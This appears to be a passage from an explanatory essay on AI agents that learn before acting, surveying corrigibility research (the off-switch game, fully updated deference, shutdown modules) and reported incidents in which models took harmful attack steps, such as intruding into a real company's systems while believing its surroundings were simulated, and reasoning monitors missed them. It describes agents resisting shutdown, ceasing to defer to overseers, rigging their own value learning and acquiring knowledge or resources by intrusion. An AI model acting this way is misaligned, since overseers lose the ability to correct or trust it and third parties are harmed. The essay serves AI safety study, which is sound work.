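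Changing the model's stated beliefs was not enough to stop it either. Before one harmful step, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the step about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

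Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realized the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. Learning more about the company's systems would not have corrected that assumption.

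Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and advises caution about individual percentages. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, its newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In these unusual tests, the models had instructions to carry out an attack, and Anthropic considers such harmful actions unlikely in ordinary use.

### Taking the judgment away from the agent

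People can set the threshold for action themselves, but a stricter threshold does not help if the agent still estimates the risk. Suppose the owners in the update example allow installation only when the risk is below 0.01%. The agent runs a third test, calculates a risk of 0.007%, and installs an update whose true risk is still about 2.1%.

A threshold works better when it applies to something the agent does not calculate, such as a record of outcomes. If 300 similar updates have caused no harm elsewhere, people can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, including any risk from the blind spot. But the record must cover enough time for harm to appear, and somebody has to take the risk of those 300 installations, so nobody should collect such a record for a danger that could end in a trap.

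A second kind of test can help much more than repeating the first. After two "safe" readings, the owners might run the update on a spare machine with its clock set to the end of the year. If this check is right 90% of the time for every kind of harmful update, a "safe" result from it lowers the true risk from 2.1% to about 0.24%, and installing then gains about 7.6 on average. But if the new check shares half of the old blind spot, the risk falls only to about 1.2%, and installing still loses on average.

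The Mythos 5 incident shows how a check can lose its independence. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Classifiers that block cyberattacks in one of Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 also judged the evidence far better than the original, although they had the same training. A checker should therefore examine the evidence before it sees the agent's argument, if it sees the argument at all.

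An agent can also hold back when its situation looks unlike anything it has learned from. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does this when an input is too far from the situations its policy was built for. Such a detector could flag the backup program's 30 failures, but it would miss the blind spot because the readings from those harmful updates look ordinary. It may also raise many false alarms. If one situation in 200 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. People who have to review every alarm may start approving everything.

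A cautious agent can detect doubt that a single model might miss by using an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and acting only when all of them agree. Suppose five models judge whether an action is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together only once in 100,000 cases. They will also disagree in about 41% of cases, so the agent will often hold back unnecessarily. But if every model gets the same 2% of cases wrong because they all learned from the same data, they will agree on the wrong answer at least 2% of the time, and adding more models will not help. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the calculation for independent errors suggests, though disagreement is still a good reason to stop.

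### When to hand over a decision

None of these remedies makes an agent perfect, so people still have to decide when it is good enough. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a decision under uncertainty. A person compares making a choice herself with leaving it to the agent. She considers how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the options and problems it will encounter.

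Leaving every decision to the agent requires a great deal. Even if the agent shares her values, she must be willing to defer to all of its expectations, a condition called total trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*:

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

Here E is the person's own expectation. An owner who knows about the blind spot can't trust the update agent this way, because when she learns that it expects to gain 9.3, she expects to lose 11.2. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when the agent's values may also differ from hers, she should delegate everything only if her values and the agent's are almost perfectly aligned.

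A flawed agent can be good enough for a particular kind of decision. In one example, a person who thinks the chance of rain is 50% will be offered a single bet on it, at a price she does not yet know. The agent always puts the chance at 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it is not. Its calibration is poor, but she should still let it choose, because it does as well as she would at very high or low prices and better at prices in between.

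Better information does not always make up for different goals. In another example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it and gain 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's goals, letting him decide would gain her about 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, whatever it holds. With these goals, letting him decide would gain her only about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

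The options available to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or its values. An agent with much better options may be worth using even if its goals differ somewhat from its owner's. But it may also have worse options. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI could use sophisticated manipulation techniques that people lack.

This result is a reason not to let an agent make every kind of intervention once it has met a single stopping rule. An agent that decides once that it knows enough, and then acts wherever it sees fit, needs total trust, which people can rarely justify. People could instead clear it for one kind of decision at a time, such as installing routine updates, and require separate evidence before it changes a payroll system. But they would be relying on their own estimates of the agent's accuracy, values and reach. An owner who, like the agent, has never thought of a fault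 that appears only at the end of the year will also approve the update.

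## Will an AI that has finished learning still accept correction?

An owner who lets an agent act too early can still limit the damage if the agent lets her stop it. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown instead of working around them. A well-known proposal for building such an agent is to leave it unsure of what people want, so that it can learn from their objections. Learning extensively before acting conflicts with this proposal, because the learning is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

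### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what she wants. When the robot is considering an action, it has three options. It can act at once without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

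If the human always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because she allows good actions and blocks bad ones. If *U* is what the action is worth to her, the robot's gain from waiting is:

Δ = min{ P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] }

The first term is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. The robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of the two, because it compares waiting with its best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the theorem that free information is never harmful, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

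Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10. A robot that is 60% confident the action is good expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting and 0.6 × 10 = 6 from waiting. At 99% confidence, it expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, so it still has a reason to wait, but a very small one.

That reason no longer holds if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If she errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 at 60% confidence. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth 9.4, which is less than the 9.8 from acting.

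| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The robot stops deferring when its confidence exceeds the human's reliability, which is 95% here. It would defer for longer if mistakes did more harm. If a bad action lost 1,000 instead of 10, it would defer until it was about 99.95% confident.

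An AI can be right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. But they warn that an agent that is overconfident about what people want will be hard to correct.

Even rare human errors can remove an AI's reason to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90, so it is 90% confident that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If her answers mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. An answer might mislead Rob because it misheard Alice, or because she was lying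 or deceiving herself.

Neth also shows that an agent can value a person's opinion without deferring to it. Suppose Alice says no, and her answers mislead 2% of the time. The chance that she would like the hotel falls to about 16%. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so Rob would book it anyway.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

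Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, developed this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose people tell an AI that it should let them stop it because they know its true objective better than it does. If the AI believes them, it has a reason to learn everything it can from them. Once it has, they have nothing more to teach it, so it no longer has that reason to defer.

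*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, but it can't tell which of the other two they want.

Suppose complete success by the AI's own standard is worth 1, and guessing between the other two products is worth 0.5. If it expects people to achieve 0.7 by that standard without its help, it should let them switch it off rather than guess. But it could also resist, find out which product they want, and make it, which would be worth nearly 1. The programmer can't convince it that people want something else entirely, because it never considered that possibility.

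Yudkowsky points out that an AI can stop deferring before it is certain, as soon as it expects that further evidence is not worth gathering. Under decision theory, a learn-first agent should stop learning at the same point. An agent that has reached this point by its own calculation is ready to act and has little reason to wait for a human's decision.

An agent could resist correction even before it finishes learning, because expecting to know more later gives it a reason to avoid being switched off now. A rule against intervening during the learning stage would help only if it also prohibited resisting shutdown and the agent followed it. Hibbard's first-stage agent avoids the problem in theory because it makes no plans.

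Losing deference matters most when the agent's confidence is mistaken. In the example with a 5% human error rate, an agent that is rightly 99% confident gains 0.4 by acting without waiting. But if it is 99% confident and such actions turn out to be good only 60% of the time, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5, so it loses 3.5 by not waiting. People who think there is more than about a 10% chance that the agent's confidence is this wrong should want it to wait, but the agent would act without waiting if it took its own confidence at face value.

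### Does an agent with the right values need correcting?

One reply is that an agent that has truly learned what people want does not need correction. The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov defends a version of this view, assuming that people's true utility function is among those the agent considers. He argues that if such an agent resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better by continuing, it is probably right, and switching it off would hurt people by their own standards. More capable agents should also make fewer mistakes about this.

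Vendrov concludes that fully updated deference does not refute the idea of making AI uncertain about its objective. He thinks the real difficulties are that designers may give the agent the wrong possibilities to consider and that competition may favor AI systems that act effectively over those with accurate beliefs. He does not claim these difficulties are easy to solve.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that people want an agent to be correctable as protection in case it fails to learn their values. Uncertainty cannot provide this protection once the agent has used all the available evidence. Its behavior then depends on whether its way of learning values leads to the right answer, the problem many researchers hoped correctability would let them avoid. Christiano accepts that uncertainty might still be useful if AI systems remain far from having used all the available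 evidence.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* published an exchange in which Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement. Russell said an AI could become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. He added that if an AI with a slightly wrong objective still gave people 99.9% of what a perfect one would, they would probably be far better off with its help than without it. Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone knows how to write would end up far from human values. The post suggests that they mainly disagree about whether an AI could become wrong about human values in a way that nobody could correct.

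*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error could cause this. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game. In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of its users and −50 to the others, and it does not know which kind of user it has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus in the agent's reward function, so the agent calculates the −50 as +54.

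In 5% of cases, the agent has the faulty function and the risky action would harm the user. The agent takes the action whatever she recommends, because it expects to earn either 2 or 54, both more than 1. These cases reduce the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while the best possible result is only 2, so the agent does more harm than good overall. An off switch does not help if the agent can choose whether to obey it, because it expects to lose 54 by shutting down. Learning more about the user does not help either, because once the agent is sure that she is the kind of user whom the action would harm, it is sure that the action is worth 54 to her.

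Testing how well the agent predicts people might not expose such an error. Carey describes an agent that follows human instructions for a while, then acts independently if it can predict them accurately. But the agent's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The agent sees the human repeatedly choose the good action, concludes its predictions are perfect, and then repeatedly performs the bad one.

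Vendrov's argument and Carey's example are compatible, since Vendrov assumes that the kind of error Carey describes does not occur. But people need an off switch most when they can't rule out such an error, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that watching human behavior will not rule it out. Even an agent with perfect values may need its factual mistakes corrected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot missing one key piece of information might choose a course of action that the human knows would be disastrous.

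### When the agent knows things the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her. But an agent that has studied for a long time will probably know many relevant things that its overseers do not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that such an agent may avoid deferring to the human even when it shares her goals and she is perfectly rational.

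In one of their examples, a human asks an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent's code is designed for either the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows only the version, and the agent knows only the type of code. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0. Otherwise it is worth:

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
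|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, the human has to decide from the version alone. She should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the agent runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The agent doesn't ask for her approval of old-style code because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

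Garber and colleagues also examine what happens when either side gains information. An agent that knows nothing useful beyond what the human knows can always defer without making the result worse, while one that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. A learn-first agent that has learned everything its overseers know would therefore never need to defer to them.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less, and so can giving the agent less information. In a variant of the example, the operating system has three versions, and the human at first knows only whether hers starts with 1 or 2. The best policy is then for the agent to ask about both types of code. When she knows the exact version, the best policy is to ask about only one type. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, so the human is better off even though the agent consults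 her less. More information never lowers the average payoff if both sides choose the best joint policy. But that guarantee covers only what the game's payoffs measure, which may not include everything people care about.

Sharing what it knows can let an agent keep deferring to the human. In the first example, suppose the agent always tells the human which type of code it has and then waits. She can run the code in the two good cases and refuse in the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2, which is better than any policy without communication. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to tell the human everything it has observed can always defer without making the result worse. But when messages are more limited, letting the agent say more can sometimes make it defer less. An agent that has studied for years would also struggle to pass on everything it knew in a form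 people could understand.

The human must also respond to the agent's warnings. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's plan is dangerous. The plan is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it is not, so she expects it to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

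The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse. Asking for approval carries a penalty of 100, perhaps because it interrupts work, and the robot expects the operator to say yes because she does not treat the question as a warning. So it goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it as soon as it asked. If the robot asked about everything, she could no longer tell from its questions which plans were dangerous.

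### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Designers could keep an agent correctable by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the agent more reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. An agent that knew almost nothing about people's preferences would have trouble deciding which action to propose. Making a learn-first agent less certain would also waste much of what it had learned.

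*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other approaches. One is to change the agent's rewards so that it is indifferent to whether people shut it down. The other is to build an agent that plans as if nobody will ever shut it down, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown. Neither approach depends on the agent being unsure of what people want.

Indifference can be fragile, though. In one of Carey's examples, the agent receives as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the off switch would earn it slightly less reward than leaving the switch alone, but it dismantles the switch if it could gain slightly by reusing the materials. Making shutdown more rewarding than continuing does not solve the problem, because the agent then shuts itself down even when it is working properly.

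Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for people to check thoroughly and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. In his example with the faulty reward function, suppose the agent must obey a shutdown order. The user recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent does anything else. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the faulty agent finds a way to act that bypasses the point where the user can stop it, so the agent must have no reason to avoid or damage the module.

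*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes making deference a goal in itself. The agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing its task. The objectives are weighted so that success at the task can never outweigh a failure to defer.

Learning does not weaken this kind of deference, because the agent gets points for waiting whether or not the human can teach it anything. In a simplified version with only two objectives, the agent receives 11 points for waiting and loses 11 for acting without approval, in addition to the value of its task. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99% confident would then expect 11 + 9.4 = 20.4 from waiting and −11 + 9.8 = −1.2 from acting. Complete certainty would raise the value of acting only to −1.

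Nayebi proves that an agent that exactly maximizes the full set of objectives will always wait in a single-round game, whatever it or the human knows. Another proof covers longer tasks and agents that learn their objectives imperfectly. It sets an upper limit on the probability of failure, which rises as the errors grow. Designers would still have to teach the agent what counts as deferring, telling the truth and causing side effects. This should be easier than teaching it everything people value, but a serious error in the deference objective could make the agent stop deferring.

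*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for changing almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. Unlike the off-switch game, the method does not assume that the agent is already trying to maximize human utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Training might also help. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's proposal that an agent becomes reliably correctable when training rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown.

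Under these proposals, a human's refusal withdraws permission, and the agent must comply even if it has nothing to learn from the refusal. In the off-switch game, a refusal is only evidence about what the human wants, so an agent with enough other evidence can ignore it.

An agent that always defers can still do harm. Nayebi proves that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent, since a person may approve a harmful action and an agent that ignores people may happen to help them. His proof that his design benefits people on average requires that they stop the agent whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutting it down. Overseers who understand much less than the agent may not foresee the harm, even if the agent would stop when asked.

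## Does an AI have a reason to keep gathering knowledge?

A learn-first agent should stop learning at some point and act on its task. Designers can set a stopping rule, but the agent's objective may still give it reasons to keep learning, or to learn in ways that nobody approved. These reasons depend on whether the agent uses knowledge to get something else or values it for its own sake.

### Knowledge as a means

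Almost any goal is easier to reach with better information and more resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It would play better with more computing power and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro expects such systems to get information by trading and using better sensors, but also by spying and breaking in.

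In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) agrees that agents will value many kinds of information as a means to their goals, but he adds exceptions. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. He compares this to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the broader argument that AI systems will tend to seek power because it is useful for so many goals.

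An agent that values knowledge only as a means should stop gathering it once more information would no longer change what it does. Hibbard points out that an agent may never reach that point in a world with random events. His agent can't be sure what state the world is in, but it can raise its utility by estimating that state more accurately, which requires it to keep observing.

The network map described earlier, for example, went out of date because nobody could predict which machines would be reconfigured. If every machine changed on a fixed schedule, an agent that had learned the schedule would not need to check them again. Most real settings have some randomness, so an agent should keep observing even after a stopping rule ends its period of study.

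### Knowledge as the goal

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said one attraction of the idea is that an agent can't fake new knowledge the way a reward-seeking agent can fake rewards by tampering with its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would plant there.

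In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite whatever reaches its sensors. An agent that seeks rewards would set its reward to the maximum and leave it there. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would feed itself inputs simple enough to predict perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself, so it would not keep using the box.

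The predicting agent illustrates a risk in designing stopping rules. Suppose a learn-first agent is allowed to act once it can predict people's choices with 95% accuracy. It could reach that accuracy by understanding people better, but also by making them easier to predict, for instance by offering them fewer options.

Orseau's original agent had a different flaw. It measured learning by how many possible worlds its observations ruled out, and it assumed that nothing in those worlds was random. Random noise rules out many such worlds, so the agent would seem to learn a lot from it, and Orseau said it might stare at a detuned television forever.

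Orseau and colleagues, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, describe a later agent that does not treat noise as information. It maximizes the expected change in its beliefs about how the world works. For a single experiment, this is:

Σₑ P(*e*) × Σᵢ P(*i* | *e*) × log₂( P(*i* | *e*) / P(*i*) )

P(*i*) is the probability of hypothesis *i* before the experiment, and P(*i* | *e*) is its probability after result *e*. If every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to the noise on a television, watching it doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis, so the logarithm and the gain are both zero.

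Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses and a test that is right 90% of the time. On average, the agent gains 0.53 bits of information from the first test and another 0.21 from the second. It can't gain more than 1 bit on average from any number of tests, because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

Cohen and colleagues make the same point about agents in general. If an agent's initial uncertainty is finite in this sense, it has only a finite amount to learn. They describe two agents that explore in this way but also seek rewards, and both explore less over time. An agent whose only goal is knowledge would have nothing else to do, so it would keep pursuing ever smaller gains in knowledge. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could learn nothing afterwards.

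Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids traps it cannot escape, but only to protect its own learning. It might not avoid a disaster for people if the disaster could teach it a great deal.

### Checking without end

An agent that values knowledge only as a means may also keep learning indefinitely, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

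Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and fixing any mistake that remains. After ten checks, the chance of a mistake is one in a trillion. An eleventh check would reduce it further, so if the agent loses nothing by checking, it has a reason to continue.

If each check reduces the agent's score by even a tiny amount, the agent should stop fairly soon. If success is worth 1 and each check subtracts a millionth, it should stop after four checks. If each subtracts a billionth, it should stop after seven. But this applies only to losses that the agent's own objective counts. If the checks use electricity that a hospital needs, the agent will count this as a loss only if its objective gives weight to the hospital. An agent that suspects a flaw in all its existing checks may also have reason to build new instruments, which could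 take far more resources than repeating the old checks.

Discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it arrives, can also limit the incentive. At a rate of 5% a year, knowledge that will be worth 1.5 in ten years is worth about 0.92 now, so the agent should not give up 1 now to get it. But discounting does not set a date after which the agent stops gathering knowledge. In Bostrom's example, an agent sends out space probes to collect resources. The agent heavily discounts the benefit of a probe launched far in the future, but it discounts the resources used for the launch at the same rate, so the launch can still be worthwhile. The same is true of a check that the agent makes far in the future.

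Limited resources force an agent to choose between checking and other work, but they also give it a reason to get more resources. Designers can instead change the goal. If the agent only needs a 99.9% chance of success, one check of its paperclips is enough. This removes its reason to keep checking but doesn't give it a reason to stop, so designers might add a small penalty for each further check. They could also set a deadline. If the task is to have 32 paperclips at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can affect whether it succeeded.

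### How gathering information does harm

These limits affect how much information an agent gathers, but not the methods it uses. An assistant trying to find out what a company's staff think may learn more from their private messages than from a survey. If its objective gives no weight to privacy, it has a reason to read those messages. An experiment may damage whatever the agent is studying, and an agent that needs more computing power to analyze the results may take it from someone else.

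Rules against such methods may not be enough. Omohundro warned in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a capable system will treat any barrier to its goal as another problem to solve. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents which had intruded on another company's systems seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scoring worked.

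*Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes how an AI might simulate people to learn about human psychology and then destroy the simulations. If the simulated people could suffer or had lives worth protecting, this would be a serious wrong, even though it affected no one outside the AI's computer. Hibbard's design might carry this risk, since it relies on detailed models of everyone whose values it serves.

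### Learning the answer it prefers

An agent that studies people can also influence them. If it will later act on what it learns about their values, it may prefer some answers to others. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses the phrase in its title for an agent's manipulation of the process that determines its own values. An agent that learns by asking questions could get the answer it wants by choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, or wording its questions to favor that answer. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

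Armstrong describes an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right goal. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which goal is right, and it already predicts that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, for a utility of 1. If it does not ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

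The agent's mistake is to ignore an answer that it can already predict. An ideal Bayesian who knows that a piece of evidence will raise a probability to 1 should raise it to 1 now. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every possible set of values *u* and every action *a*:

E[ P(*u* is correct) after *a* ] = P(*u* is correct) now

An agent that followed this rule would already be sure that cake was the right answer, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question. It could still learn, because an answer it could not predict might raise or lower the probability. Armstrong shows that the rule must also hold given any fact the agent might discover. Otherwise the agent might avoid finding out, for example, that the right option is whichever one is harder.

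*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends this work to agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. It gives the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and so asks the mother. If asking her carried a penalty of 1, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet the penalty makes asking the mother worse whether success is measured as a banker or as a doctor.

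Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choices can change what it should expect to learn. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always leads to banking and asking the father always leads to medicine. If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, and the child couldn't predict their answers, the process would be unriggable.

An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch to earning the reward if its own side loses. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will depend on white winning, so the switch doesn't change which outcome the agent should expect to be rewarded for. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will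 choose to be rewarded for losing.

To rule this out, the correct reward function must depend only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process "uninfluenceable". In simplified notation, the probability of a reward function *R* must be:

P(*R* | history) = Σ P(*R* | world) × P(world | history)

The sum runs over the worlds the agent might be in. The designers fix P(*R* | world) in advance, so the agent's actions can only help it find out which world it is in. The same would be true for the child if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would then reveal the answer without affecting it.

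In one of the researchers' simulations, both parents would have told the agent to become a doctor. The agent could collect money, which was worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which was worth 1 to a doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent with a riggable process learned to avoid both parents and take the money. It valued this at 4.9 because it still gave banking a probability of one half, but its reward by the correct standard was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

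Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. For example, they might tell the agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that about what the person would have written.

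This solution requires the designers to decide a great deal in advance, including how the agent should work out what would have happened. It also conflicts with letting people correct the agent's learning, since Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Letting people fix mistakes in what the agent is learning therefore gives the agent something to manipulate.

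Armstrong thinks this problem is worse when an agent updates its values while performing tasks, so learning before acting should help. Hibbard's first-stage agent takes no actions, so it cannot choose whom to ask. But a learn-first agent that chooses its own questions can still steer the answers if it is already planning what it will do once it is allowed to act.

### Would a curious AI protect people?

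Some people hope that a desire for knowledge would make AI safer. Elon Musk made this argument in July 2023 when he discussed the plans of his company xAI. He said that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than a world without it (Fortune, 2023). He said the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids were probably less interesting to him than people. A later article in Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to train xAI's models this way. In July 2025 he still thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, but said that he would want to be there to see it even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

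The argument is partly convincing. If something is destroyed before anyone has studied it, learning about it later may be impossible, so a curious AI would have a reason to keep people alive for a time. Unlike an asteroid, people also keep producing new ideas and art.

But Musk compares humanity with lifeless rock, and an AI would have other options. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, which quotes a similar comparison between Earth and Mars. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has since argued that an AI that cared most about truth would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a very efficient means of discovering truths.

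A curious AI could also come to value people less as it learned about them. Suppose that studying humanity yields 100 units of knowledge in the first year and half as much in each year after that, while another use of the same resources would yield 40 units every year. By the third year, studying people would yield only 25 units, and the AI would learn more by replacing them. The yield might not fall if people kept surprising the AI, but an AI that valued surprises might prefer war to peace.

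An AI's interest in people would not ensure that it treated them well. Scientists find mice interesting but often kill them in experiments. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on an online forum, suggests that an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture. The post also argues that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it good values. If so, developers who knew how to make an AI maximally curious would do better to try to give it good values instead, since people would then not have to rely on remaining interesting.

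### Knowledge and the power to do harm

Even when an agent gathers knowledge harmlessly, it becomes more capable. An agent that has studied a company's network for a year knows which machines the payroll depends on and where the backups are. If it then acts on a mistaken goal, it can do more damage than an agent that knows little.

Suppose a period of study lowers the chance that an agent has the wrong objective from 10% to 5%, but raises the damage it could do with that objective from 10 units to 100. The expected damage rises from 1 unit to 5. The study would have to reduce the chance of a wrong objective below 1% to make the agent safer on average. Bostrom argues that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so designers cannot assume that an agent's goals will improve as it learns about the world.

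Designers could limit this danger by letting an agent learn only what its task requires. An agent that tidies a server needs to know which files are in use, but not how to disable the backups. Learning is harder to restrict when an agent has a broad task and is meant to learn extensively before acting. Its designers want it to understand the world well enough to avoid mistakes, and much of that knowledge would also help it do harm if its objective were wrong.

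## Can an AI learn safely while it acts?

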